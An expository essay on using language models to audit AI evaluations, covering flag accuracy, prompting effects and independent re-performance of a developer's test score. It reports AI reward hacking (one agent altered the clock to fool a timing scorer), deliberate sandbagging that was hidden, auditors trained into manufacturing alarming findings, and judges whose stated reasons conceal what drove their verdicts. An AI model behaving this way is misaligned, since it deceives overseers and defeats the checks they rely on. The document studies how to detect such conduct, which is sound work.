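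A test of RiskTagger, which grades cryptocurrency addresses for suspected laundering, shows why a repeat run matters. Adding false high-risk tags changed the grades of 21 out of 40 addresses, but running the same inputs again without the tags also changed 21 out of 40. The experiment gives no sign that the tags had any effect beyond the model's ordinary inconsistency, so it doesn't show that the model trusts tags too much.

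A tool can also fail without anyone noticing. In the first runs of the Bitcoin system, the judge's text limit was so short that the server cut off part of its prompt. In a later test on the 120 cases, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of them with the short limit, but returned one in every case with a longer limit. The system kept flagging transactions in both conditions because the wallet rule didn't need the judge, so an auditor who counted flags would not have noticed the failure.

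Automated checks on a model's citations can also create false confidence. The Bitcoin system confirms that a quoted regulation appears in the retrieved text. When Chaughule and colleagues swapped in regulations that didn't apply, Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 90% of the violating cases, and 50 of its 123 flags quoted one of those regulations word for word as the basis. Every quotation passed the check because the words were in the retrieved text, but an auditor would be wrong to treat that as support for the verdict.

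Evidence that models neglect good tools is thinner. *When AI Snitches*, a post about AI auditing agents from the software vendor Maxim AI, says that such agents don't always use their tools as a human expert would, and that some tools go unused if the underlying model isn't goal-directed enough. It gives no numbers, and an agent may leave a tool unused because it doesn't know what the tool is for or has already settled on an answer, rather than out of aversion. To establish aversion, a researcher would have to give the agent identical findings from a tool and from a person, as Commerford and colleagues did with auditors.

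### When people rely on the model's flags

METR is not the only evaluator that uses language models to read transcripts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has built tools of this kind to find cheating in its own tests, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of model calls, by the account of Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

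Hall and Thompson tested how well models do this job. They mainly used METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. They focused on reward hacking (cheating on a task by exploiting its rules or scoring) and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). They added a second dataset, of risky behaviour by agents working for real users.

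The reward hacking and sandbagging examples in MALT have different origins. METR found 103 cases of reward hacking that models committed without being prompted to. It found no severe natural cases of sandbagging, so it produced most of those examples by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and hide it. METR then had another model delete references to those instructions from the reasoning. The edited transcripts can look like deliberate sabotage, but METR warns that many are more obvious than a real attempt would be.

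In METR's original test, each reviewing model read a transcript in pieces and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10. To compare models, METR set each one's threshold so that it flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, then counted how many of the bad ones it flagged. METR chose 5% because its staff could check about that many false alarms during an evaluation. The best models caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

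Hall and Thompson repeated the test with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to classify the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

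These catch rates are impressive but call for some caution. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking. GPT-5 was also METR's best reviewer a year earlier, at 87%. Because the model is the same, the gap probably reflects differences in the transcripts or the set-up, and there are so few natural examples that a handful of cases noticeably changes the rate. Detection of sandbagging has not improved because deliberate failure can look exactly like ordinary failure, while cheating usually leaves traces in the code.

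AI reviewers also miss things that a person would find obvious. In one transcript, an agent that had to make a program run faster changed the computer's clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0, with the explanation that the agent hadn't tampered with any timers. An auditor prone to automation bias might find that explanation reassuring because it specifically mentions timer tampering, which is what o4-mini missed.

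A good average on test transcripts is also weak evidence of how well a reviewer will handle a particular kind of case. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes how Anthropic used AI to review more than 140,000 transcripts for signs that its models had broken into real systems during security tests, and the review missed this behaviour. The reviewer flagged about 1% of the actions when it saw Claude's reasoning, which treated the surroundings as a simulation, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results.

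When METR hid the reasoning in MALT, by contrast, detection of reward hacking barely changed and detection of sandbagging got worse. These results are consistent with the earlier ones if the effect of hiding reasoning depends on where the evidence of misconduct is. A sandbagging agent may reveal its intention only in its reasoning, while the Claude models' reasoning contained a mistaken but innocent account of actions that looked bad on their own.

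### The arithmetic of rare misconduct

The chance that a flag is right depends on how common misconduct is, as well as on the model's catch rate and false alarm rate. Suppose a model catches 80% of misconduct, with 5% false alarms, and reviews 10,000 transcripts, 1% of which contain misconduct. It catches 80 of the 100 bad transcripts and also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 495. Only 80 of the 575 flags, or about 14%, are real. A reader who sees only the 80% and 5% figures could easily assume that a flag is probably right.

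In general:

share of flags that are real = (detection rate × prevalence) ÷ (detection rate × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

The table keeps detection at 80% and false alarms at 5%, and changes only the prevalence.

| Transcripts with misconduct | Real flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
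| 4% | 320 | 480 | 40% |
| 62% | 4,960 | 190 | 96% |

The last row matches the share of misconduct among the MALT transcripts that people had fully reviewed, so a reviewer that looks excellent on that dataset can be wrong about most of its flags in ordinary use. The 2% row is closer to ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. OpenTools summarises Hall and Thompson's false-alarm burden as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, the same ratio as in the 4% row.

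If 1% of transcripts are bad, a reviewer that caught all of them would raise the share of flags that are correct only to 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 62%. A reviewer's catch rate is therefore of little use without its false alarm rate, so *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures both misses and false alarms on 3,010 paired examples of good and bad behaviour.

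Training can increase false alarms if it rewards only findings. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. When the reward depended on how concerning a result looked, or on identifying the planted behaviour, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Rosu and Wang then based the reward on a comparison between two investigations and included targets with nothing to find. Those harmless targets were necessary to keep false alarms low. An audit firm that tests its reviewer only on known failures would also miss a tendency to raise false alarms.

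The AI reviewer is still useful despite its false alarms, because reading 575 flagged transcripts is far less work than reading 10,000, and an auditor who reads them all will find one real case for about every seven flags. But if auditors react to the false alarms by following up only half the flags, chosen more or less at random, they will find about 40 of the 100 bad transcripts instead of 80. The same AI reviewer can produce automation bias in a newcomer who trusts its advertised accuracy and algorithm aversion in a colleague who has just read 30 false alarms.

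Hall and Thompson conclude that models aren't yet a feasible way to catch nearly every instance, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The second claim is plausible because known errors can be subtracted:

estimated prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the 1% example, the reviewer flags 5.75% of transcripts, so the estimated misconduct rate is (5.75 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 1%. But the auditor has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the auditor assumes 5% and the true rate is 4.5%, the estimate falls to 0.3%. If the true rate is 5.5%, it rises to 1.7%. A rate of 5% measured on MALT's 1,014 checked harmless transcripts has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so errors of half a point are likely. The method works better when misconduct is common, or when an auditor compares two versions of a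 system using the same reviewer and similar tasks.

The detection rate is harder to check in ordinary use than the false-alarm rate. Among the 9,425 transcripts that the model didn't flag, 20 contain misconduct, so an auditor sampling them at random would read about 470 for each case found. In practice, an auditor has to measure misses by planting known cases among the transcripts, and the accuracy of that measurement depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real misconduct.

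## Warnings, written justification and accountability

The easiest way to reduce a reviewer's errors is to change its instructions. With a sentence or two in the prompt, an auditor can warn a language model about a bias, ask it to argue the opposite case or give written reasons, or tell it that someone will check its work. But these instructions can replace one kind of error with another. If they make the reviewer flag problems more readily, it will usually miss fewer faults but raise more false alarms.

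### Warnings

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the simplest warning, an instruction to ignore the anchor. Their questions came from a prediction game. One asked the models to predict the temperature at a beer festival in Ottawa, given the previous Sunday's temperature (68°F) and another player's prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. GPT-4o's average answers under the two predictions differed by 15.3 degrees, and by 15.6 degrees when it was told to ignore the prediction. Across 12 such questions, neither the instruction nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced anchoring in GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

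Those models are long out of date, and warnings have worked better on newer ones. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a factual question, after adding invented citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong one. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 78.8% of the time without a warning and 90.6% with a warning about such cues. The small Gemma 4 26B improved from 51.0% to 74.8%. Warnings about other biases helped less, and a warning about the order of the answers made Claude slightly less consistent.

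In this test, however, the citations were always on the wrong answer, so a judge that distrusted every citation would have had a perfect score. The same judge would be a poor reviewer of a file in which the better evidence also has the better references. The results therefore show that the warning helps when citations are misleading, but they can't show whether it also makes a judge distrust sound ones.

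Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Grounded but Not Immune*. Their judges checked the work of AI agents and could run code or query databases. After a judge reached a verdict, the researchers ran it again with a note in the prompt claiming, without evidence, that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 18% of its correct verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones, where the note happened to be right. A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut these rates to 5% and 12%.

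So the warning prevents 13 bad changes in every hundred cases where the note is wrong, and 18 good changes in every hundred where it is right. If the note is right in a share q of the cases where it disagrees with the judge, then:

change in accuracy (percentage points) = 13 × (1 − q) − 18 × q

This is positive when q is below about 42%. On these figures, an auditor should warn the model about opinions from a developer's staff if those opinions are usually wrong when they conflict with the logs, but not about objections from a careful colleague who is usually right. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see. The warning Infobip's researchers gave GPT-4.1 was also only a partial remedy.

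A warning can also overcorrect. Jhang told models how an everyday situation had turned out, then asked them to set that aside and say how likely the outcome had seemed beforehand. The curse of knowledge would have raised their estimates, but four of the model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave slightly lower estimates than they had without knowing the outcome. When Jhang dropped the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's estimates rose by 3.9 percentage points. An auditor could not tell from a single answer whether the instruction had corrected too much or too little.

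### The opposite case and the sceptical role

Asking a reviewer to consider the opposite case is a more specific instruction than a warning. When Jhaveri and colleagues told models to make each test the opposite of the last, the models found more hidden rules. But an unnecessary test in that game only uses up a turn. In a review, an argument against a sound verdict can overturn it, as happened to auditors in Chung's experiment whose first judgments were accurate.

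Lou and Sun tried a numerical version by showing GPT-4 both predictions at once. For the Ottawa question, its average answer was 68.5°F, close to the 68°F it gave with neither. The method worked on the eight of 12 questions where the two predictions were on either side of the model's original answer. This is weak evidence of better thinking, because 68 is the midpoint of 60 and 76, and also the previous Sunday's temperature. GPT-4 may have just averaged the predictions. An auditor would also struggle to use the method, because a developer reports one score, and choosing a second number to balance it requires some idea of the right answer.

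Asking a model for several estimates makes it produce its own alternatives. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates, anchoring decreased in Qwen3-8B but increased in gpt-oss-120b. The effects were similarly mixed on a simpler task, in which models were told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answers 10.7 points further from 100% and Sonnet 5.5's 4.2 points closer.

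In a follow-up, Jhang measured the effect of asking models to attach weights to their estimates separately from the effect of using those weights. Asking for the weights raised three measures of error by between 2.1 and 3.9 points. Using them to calculate the average, instead of counting the estimates equally, changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. Most of the harm therefore came from the request, which changed the estimates themselves, so an auditor can't assume that requiring an extra line of output is harmless.

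Giving the model a sceptical role makes sense only if it is too trusting, and in some kinds of review it is already too suspicious. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review 114 pairs of hardware designs written in code, each pair containing one correct and one faulty design. The models saw one design at a time. Altogether they missed 59 faults and rejected 325 correct designs. GPT-4.1 missed fewer than 2% of the faults but rejected 59% of the correct designs, so more scepticism could hardly improve it. Brown and colleagues similarly found that on four of their five datasets, a false note led judges to fail good work more easily than to pass bad work.

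*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), a report on 21 LLM judges used at the education company MagicSchool, describes the same problem in production. It recommends softening the judges' prompts but keeping a set of severe failures that they must always catch. An auditor who makes a prompt more sceptical also needs the reverse check, a set of sound files that the reviewer must approve.

Comparisons between prompts also depend on whether false alarms are measured as a count or as a share of all criticisms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers, and a panel decided which of their criticisms were clearly false. On machine-learning papers, a structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's false criticisms from 12 to 9. But it also cut the total number of criticisms from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%. On astrophysics papers, the same prompt lowered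 the share of false criticisms for GPT-5.5 and raised it for Claude.

None of these experiments gives a model the role of a sceptical auditor and reports both kinds of error on an assurance file. The closest is the experiment that used a warning about earlier reviews, but the warning was to distrust one source rather than everything.

### Written reasons

Auditors write memos to justify their conclusions, and the form of the memo can change the conclusion. *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees* (Agoglia, Kida and Hanno, 2003) had auditors assess a client's control environment, meaning the management attitudes and structures on which its other controls depend. The case came from a real client that had suffered a fraud. Some auditors wrote a memo supporting their conclusion, some a balanced memo, and some a component memo, which set out the important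 positive and negative evidence for each part of the task.

The auditors who wrote the component memo, which sounds the most thorough, were the most confident that the client's controls would prevent fraud. Further analysis suggested that they were more confident because writing about every part drew attention to a larger share of the client's good features. Most of the client's features were good, as they can be even where fraud is present. The type of memo also affected the judgments of the auditors who reviewed the work.

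A language model could make the same mistake with the 300 weapons questions. Suppose it has to comment on ten parts of the test, and nine are sound. Its memo will list nine strengths and one weakness, a crashed search tool, although the crash alone is enough to undermine the score. The auditor could instead ask for the single finding that would most change the conclusion.

Having to give reasons may also fail to remove a bias. *Justification and Self Review* (2009) reports that inexperienced auditors let a client's likeability affect their assessment of fraud risk, and that requiring justification was not enough to prevent this.

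Whether a model gives its reasons before or after its verdict matters a great deal, because each part of its answer depends on the parts already written. A verdict on the first line therefore influences the explanation that follows. Mahmud's standard prompt asked for the verdict first. In one response, Gemma 4 marked a design as correct and then explained that the design did the opposite of what the specification required.

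Mahmud tested two changes on three models that normally gave short answers. One put the reasons before the verdict. The other told the model to trace the design's logic step by step. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with the standard prompt.

| Order of the answer | No instruction to trace | Instruction to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | Baseline | −1 on average |
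| Reasons first | +8 on average | +11 to +16 |

Tracing the logic helped only when the model did it before giving a verdict. Most of the gain came from fewer false rejections, so this is one of the few changes that made reviewers more accurate without making them more likely to reject. Models that already reasoned at length before answering changed little. An auditor using a small or inexpensive model should therefore have it give its verdict last.

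### What the reasons reveal

A written reason can describe the evidence accurately without being what produced the verdict. Mahmud checked only whether the reasons were accurate. When models correctly flagged a faulty design, 94% of their explanations named the real fault. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs and correctly explained only 41%, so many of its right answers were partly luck.

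To check whether a model's stated reasons include what influenced its judgment, researchers have to change something and see whether the reasons mention it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and briefly explain the choice. They labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual answers, the swap changed the share of cases in which GPT-4o preferred the first text by 30 percentage points. On creative writing, it changed Claude 3 Haiku's share by 71 points. Neither model mentioned the date in its explanations.

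The date appeared more often in some judges' explanations. It appeared in 57% of Qwen3-235B's explanations of factual choices, but the swap still changed the model's preference by 32 points. On creative writing, it appeared in only 5% of explanations, though the swap had nearly as large an effect. An auditor who searched the explanations for this bias would have found almost no sign of it in the creative writing task.

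The models are old and gave their reasons in a short note after the verdict, so the results don't show how faithful a current model's longer reasoning is. This is hard to learn from developers' disclosures. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish some tests of whether stated reasoning reflects the real process, but that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set.

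A model's stated reasons can still show that it deferred to an outside opinion. Brown and colleagues classed 67% to 75% of the correct verdicts that two Claude models had abandoned as cases where the model investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. But an explanation that mentions no outside opinion is poor evidence that none had an effect. It is safer to remove the opinion, run the review again and compare the verdicts.

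Auditors' accounts of their own judgment have a similar weakness. *Predecisional distortion of information by auditors and salespersons* (2000) found that both professions interpreted new information in favour of the option they already preferred, apparently without noticing. Accountability may improve these accounts. In an experiment by Johnson, auditors assessed the risk that 20 items of inventory had become obsolete. Those who expected to explain their judgments to a reviewer agreed with each other more and had more insight into their own judgments than those who stayed anonymous. However, the experiment doesn't show that their judgments were more accurate.

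### Answering to someone whose view is known

Accountability can bias a reviewer's judgment when the reviewer already knows what the person in charge thinks. In *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review* (Wilks, 2002), auditors judged whether a company could stay in business. Some learned the partner's view before evaluating the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. Those who learned it beforehand rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view, and their final judgments were closer to it.

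Both groups knew the partner's view before giving a final judgment, so a simple wish to agree can't explain the difference. In Wilks's second experiment, auditors expected subordinates to agree with a superior, but didn't expect more agreement when subordinates learned the superior's view earlier. A partner who reads the work of a subordinate who learned the partner's view early will therefore probably mistake some of the agreement for independent support.

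The expert's note in Brown and colleagues' experiment is a close parallel to the partner's view in Wilks's, but it seems to have worked differently. The partner's view changed how Wilks's auditors read the evidence, whereas the Claude judges mostly read it correctly and then gave way to the note. This comparison is uncertain because Brown and colleagues used other language models to classify the failures, partly from what the judges wrote. Either way, an auditor can keep the partner's view out of the model's prompt until the model has assessed the evidence. The wording of the prompt also matters, since asserting that a fault was present influenced Sonnet far more than asking it to check for one.

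### A reviewer with no career to lose

Accountability involves both a motive, which is fear of the consequences, and the extra checking that people do because of it. Because a model has no job or reputation to protect, one could argue that accountability can't improve its reviews, but this conflates the motive with the checking.

Auditors can benefit from checking their own work even when no one else will review it. Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self‐review*, found that junior staff auditors gave too much weight to the latest evidence when judging whether a company could survive, and that a simple self-review procedure eliminated this bias. Kennedy had found no such bias in earlier tests of professional auditors, so it may depend on experience or the task. Accountability without a review procedure is less reliable. In the experiment with auditors and salespeople,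 it slightly reduced the salespeople's distortion of evidence but did not reduce the auditors' distortion. Either accountability is already a habit for auditors, as Kennedy guessed, or more effort doesn't help people correct an error they can't see.

An auditor can instruct a model to review its work, so fear isn't needed to prompt the review. When Yin and colleagues had model judges criticise their first verdicts and reconsider, results improved in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. It made almost no difference whether they told the judge that the verdict was its own or another model's. But the check has to suit the error. Of the 106 pairs that Claude got wrong, whether because of invented citations or for other reasons, self-criticism corrected 28, while the warning corrected 62. Claude typically identified a citation as fake but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

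Telling a model that it is accountable is a poor substitute for checking its work. In the experiment with Polish criminal cases, telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its verdict made it more sensitive to the order of the evidence.

More computation lets a model check its work but doesn't determine what it checks. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that switching on reasoning made the small Qwen 3 4B more resistant to every bias tested. With long-winded wrong answers, for example, its consistency rose from 73.9% to 83.5%. Yet reasoning did not reduce anchoring in Claude Haiku 4.5. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the two Claude judges deferred to the false note more often in runs where they investigated longer, while two open-weight judges deferred less often. Harder cases may take longer, so this doesn't prove that longer investigation made Claude more deferential,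 but it doesn't support the idea that more work is enough.

Training can make checking a habit. After Jhaveri and colleagues trained a model on games in which it had looked for counterexamples, it also did better on the Blicket test, a different puzzle about working out what activates a machine. The result depends on what the training rewards. *An accountability framework for financial statement auditors* criticises regulators for mostly penalising bad outcomes instead of rewarding good judgment processes, and training can have the same fault. When Bi and colleagues rewarded a model only for deciding correctly whether to close an investigation, its decisions improved but changed less when key evidence was removed.

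The model's lack of a career to protect therefore matters less for checks that the auditor can specify in advance, but it may matter more for other checks. An auditor worried about a lawsuit might open a log that no checklist mentions, while a model will do so only if its training or instructions lead it to.

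## Repeating the work independently

Instead of warning the reviewer not to be swayed by the developer's answer, an auditor can have it redo the work without seeing that answer. If the reviewer hasn't seen the developer's figure, the figure can't have influenced its result, however biased the reviewer is. The result can still be wrong, and if the reviewer and developer both depend on the same faulty tool, their results will be wrong in the same way.

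### Re-performance and the auditor's own estimate

PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, defines re-performance as the independent execution of procedures or controls that company personnel originally performed. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish version of the international standard, defines it in almost the same words. Both list recalculation, which only checks the arithmetic, as a separate procedure. If a developer reports that a model answered 54 of 300 questions correctly, a reviewer who divides 54 by 300 and gets 18% has only recalculated the score. To re-perform the test, the reviewer would have to put the 300 questions to the model again.

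Some auditors of smaller companies tested the main assumptions of an estimate only by asking about them, redoing the arithmetic, or both. PCAOB staff list this among the common failings in such audits.

Auditors can develop their own figure for an estimate, such as the value of an investment with no market price, but they generally don't have to. PCAOB's *AS 2501* lets them form an independent expectation and compare it with the company's figure, test the company's process, look at what happened after the date of the estimate, or combine these approaches. The international equivalent, *International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 540 (Revised)*, has a similar option to the first, which it calls developing an auditor's point estimate or range.

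The American standard, AS 2501, doesn't require auditors to work blind either. Auditors who form their own expectation must consider the company's process and significant assumptions, so that they don't overlook a relevant factor. They may use the company's data if they test it. They could do all of this after seeing the company's figure, and the experiment by Pike and colleagues shows that seeing it can affect their expectation. With a language model, the auditor can describe the developer's method to a session without revealing the result.

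### What has to be separate

A reviewer repeating the developer's work can use its own inputs and method or reuse the developer's. The table shows what each kind of repeat still shares with the developer's work and what the reviewer could miss in the weapons test, where the search tool crashed in 126 of the 300 runs.

| What the auditor does | What it shares with the developer | What it could miss |
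|---|---|---|
| Re-marks the developer's transcripts | Questions, runs and software | A crash that looks like a wrong answer |
| Re-runs the questions with the developer's software | Questions and software | The same crash, happening again |
| Re-runs the questions with its own software | Questions | Training that taught the model to fail these particular questions |
| Builds a new test | Only the model | A model that differs from the one on sale |

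The second row is the easiest to misjudge. If a fault in the developer's software causes the crashes, an outside auditor who runs that software will get about 18% again, and the agreement will look like strong confirmation.

In every row, the reviewer should also reach its result before it sees the claim. Deleting the score from the file may not be enough. If the developer has announced the 18%, a reviewer with web access can find it, and a model trained after the announcement may have learned it.

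The last requirement is that the reviewer has no stake in the result, because small choices, such as how to mark a borderline answer, can determine whether a score passes a threshold. If the auditor repeats the work with the developer's own model, it would be sensible to redo part of it with another company's model.

### Solving the problem before judging the answer

LLM judges do better after working out their own answer, provided that the answer is right. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had finance professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Human annotators marked 1,200 answers from six models. Five of those models then acted as judges, choosing between a right and a wrong answer. The measure of agreement with the annotators was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1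 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The table shows the results for GPT-4o, divided by whether it had been able to answer the question itself.

| What GPT-4o had beside the two answers | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own earlier answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
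| A human expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

When GPT-4o judged with its own answer, agreement (measured by kappa) rose by 0.08 if that answer was right and fell by 0.14 if it was wrong. At those rates, solving the question first helps only if the judge gets more than about 64% of the questions right. GPT-4o got 68% of the finance questions and 75% of the others right, so it probably gained little overall. The 64% threshold is rough because kappas don't average exactly and the figures for wrongly answered questions are uncertain by 0.08 or 0.09.

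A correct reference helped in both columns, and it helped most on questions the judge could not answer correctly itself. With a correct reference, the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o did without one. When Krumdick and colleagues used references that people had edited to contain an error, kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports the same pattern for structured exam questions, where a correct solution improved the models' marking and an incorrect one made it worse.

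A judge with no reference has to supply the standard itself. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, treat such a judge as solving the problem and then checking whether the two answers match. On that assumption, the chance that it rates a right answer above a wrong one (counting ties as half) is:

discrimination = ½ × (1 + c − r)

Here c is the chance that the judge's own solution is right, and r is the chance that it makes the same mistake as a wrong answer under review. A judge with c = 0.7 and r = 0.1 scores 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing. If r rises to 0.3 because the two models have correlated errors, the score falls to 0.70 even though c is unchanged. In the experiments, judges were no better than chance on research mathematics but usable on factual questions and graduate science. The formula applies to questions with a single right answer, and it understates the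 score of a judge that can use a shortcut, such as noticing that an answer has the wrong units.

*S2J* (2025) found that model judges sometimes misjudge answers to problems they can solve, which is a reason to make them solve the problem explicitly. The prompt in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) did this by telling the judge to write its own answer before judging any other. But the prompt also contained the two answers under review, so the judge could have read them before writing its own. Krumdick and colleagues avoided this problem because their judges had answered the questions earlier, as ordinary test-takers. An auditor can do the same by having one session solve the problem and another compare that solution with the answer under review.

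Solving a problem before reviewing someone else's answer suits questions that have one answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had judges look for errors in news summaries. Seeing the original article made the judges' complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain, presumably because a good summary can differ from the reference without being wrong. An auditor's own figure is therefore a good standard for checking a test score. It would be riskier to have a model write its own risk assessment and then grade the developer's by how closely it matches.

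### Reading the log or recomputing the answer

The best recent evidence comes from Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*. They took 755 questions about solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a certain type, and computed the answers from 45,441 records of real devices. Qwen3-14B answered the questions in six set-ups. In the most accurate set-up, it could query the device database and answered 52.6% of the questions correctly.

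Claude Opus 5.5 then judged those answers. The table shows how often it accepted a wrong one from the database set-up.

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.6% |
| Retrieved passages, the queries and their results | 26.0% |
| The independently computed answer | 0.8% |

In auditing terms, the second row is inspection and the third depends on re-performance. By inspecting the queries, Claude noticed that one had calculated a mean instead of a median and that another had mixed lead-free cells with cells containing lead, but it still passed a quarter of the wrong answers. The wrong answers it passed are quite possibly the ones that matter most in an audit, because a wrong answer with a tidy query behind it looks better documented than a guess.

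When Han and colleagues had Claude judge 300 answers again, it repeated at least 97% of its verdicts in every condition, including those where it was often wrong, so its consistency did not show that it was accurate. Its errors could also cancel out in the total. When Claude could see the queries, its verdicts implied that the database set-up was right 52.2% of the time, almost exactly the true figure, even though it had rejected 24.2% of the right answers and accepted 26.0% of the wrong ones. An auditor whose total matches the developer's should therefore still compare the results question by question.

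The experiment doesn't show that Claude can re-perform the work, because a program computed the answers and Claude only compared them. A reviewer with access to the 45,441 records might have written the right queries or repeated Qwen's mistakes.

### Agents that repeat whole studies

Agents have become good at re-running published research when the original code and data are available. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of this skill, and then 95% after researchers gave it better software to work with and corrected grading errors. An auditor could use an agent to re-run a developer's evaluation from its code, but the agent would also repeat any mistake in that code, as in the second row of the table of repeats.

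Explaining a discrepancy has been harder for language models than finding one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 financial statements with planted errors, along with invented transactions to check them against. In a sample of 150 statements with one error each, it recognised that every statement was wrong, identified the faulty entry in 74% of cases, and completed the whole audit, which included citing the relevant accounting standard and correcting the table, in only 4%. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the 4% is weak evidence about current models. Explaining a discrepancy may still be harder for them than finding one, because noticing that two figures differ requires less knowledge than finding out why.

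### The procedure for the weapons test

An auditor with access to the model could check the developer's 18% as follows.

1. *Separate the file.* A person or a simple program removes the score, the developer's explanation and last year's verdict from everything the reviewing sessions will read. The questions, the test plan and the raw transcripts stay.
2. *Fix the rules.* The auditor writes down the number of runs, the settings, the treatment of crashes and refusals, and the size of difference that will need an explanation.
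3. *Check the model.* The auditor confirms that the model under test is the version in the announcement, for example by comparing its answers to a set of harmless prompts with those of the product on sale.
4. *Check the answer key.* One session solves the 300 questions without seeing the developer's key, and a biologist settles every question where the two disagree.
5. *Re-mark the transcripts.* A fresh session marks all 300 against the checked key as right, wrong, refused or "tool failed".
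6. *Re-run the test.* An agent puts the questions to the model three times with the auditor's own search tool, and once with the developer's software.
7. *Add new questions.* The auditor's specialists write 60 that the developer has never seen.
8. *Compare.* The auditor saves these results so that nobody can change them, opens the developer's score sheet and compares the two question by question.
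9. *Explain the differences.* Only now does a session read the developer's account of why the score fell.

In the running example, re-marking separates the 126 tool failures from the wrong answers. The re-runs with the auditor's search tool average 31%, the same as the original runs in which the tool worked. Re-runs with the developer's software score 18% again, and the model gets 19 of the 60 new questions right (32%). Together these results suggest that the search tool caused the low score. They also put the model above the 25% threshold for extra safeguards, and the developer's explanation about removing biology papers doesn't easily account for them.

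The fourth step needs a person because judges and reference answers can both be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers GPT-4 wrote for 40 questions in a widely used test and found that 15 were wrong or had invalid reasoning. Even with a correct reference answer, a judge can still mark answers wrongly. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with the answer they would otherwise accept.

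### When the two figures differ

When a repeated test gives a different result, the difference alone doesn't show who is wrong. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, ran the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better software around the model or a different selection of problems. The released model was also a different version from the one announced. Both figures may have been accurate, but a customer who bought o3 because of the first figure would have been disappointed by the released model.

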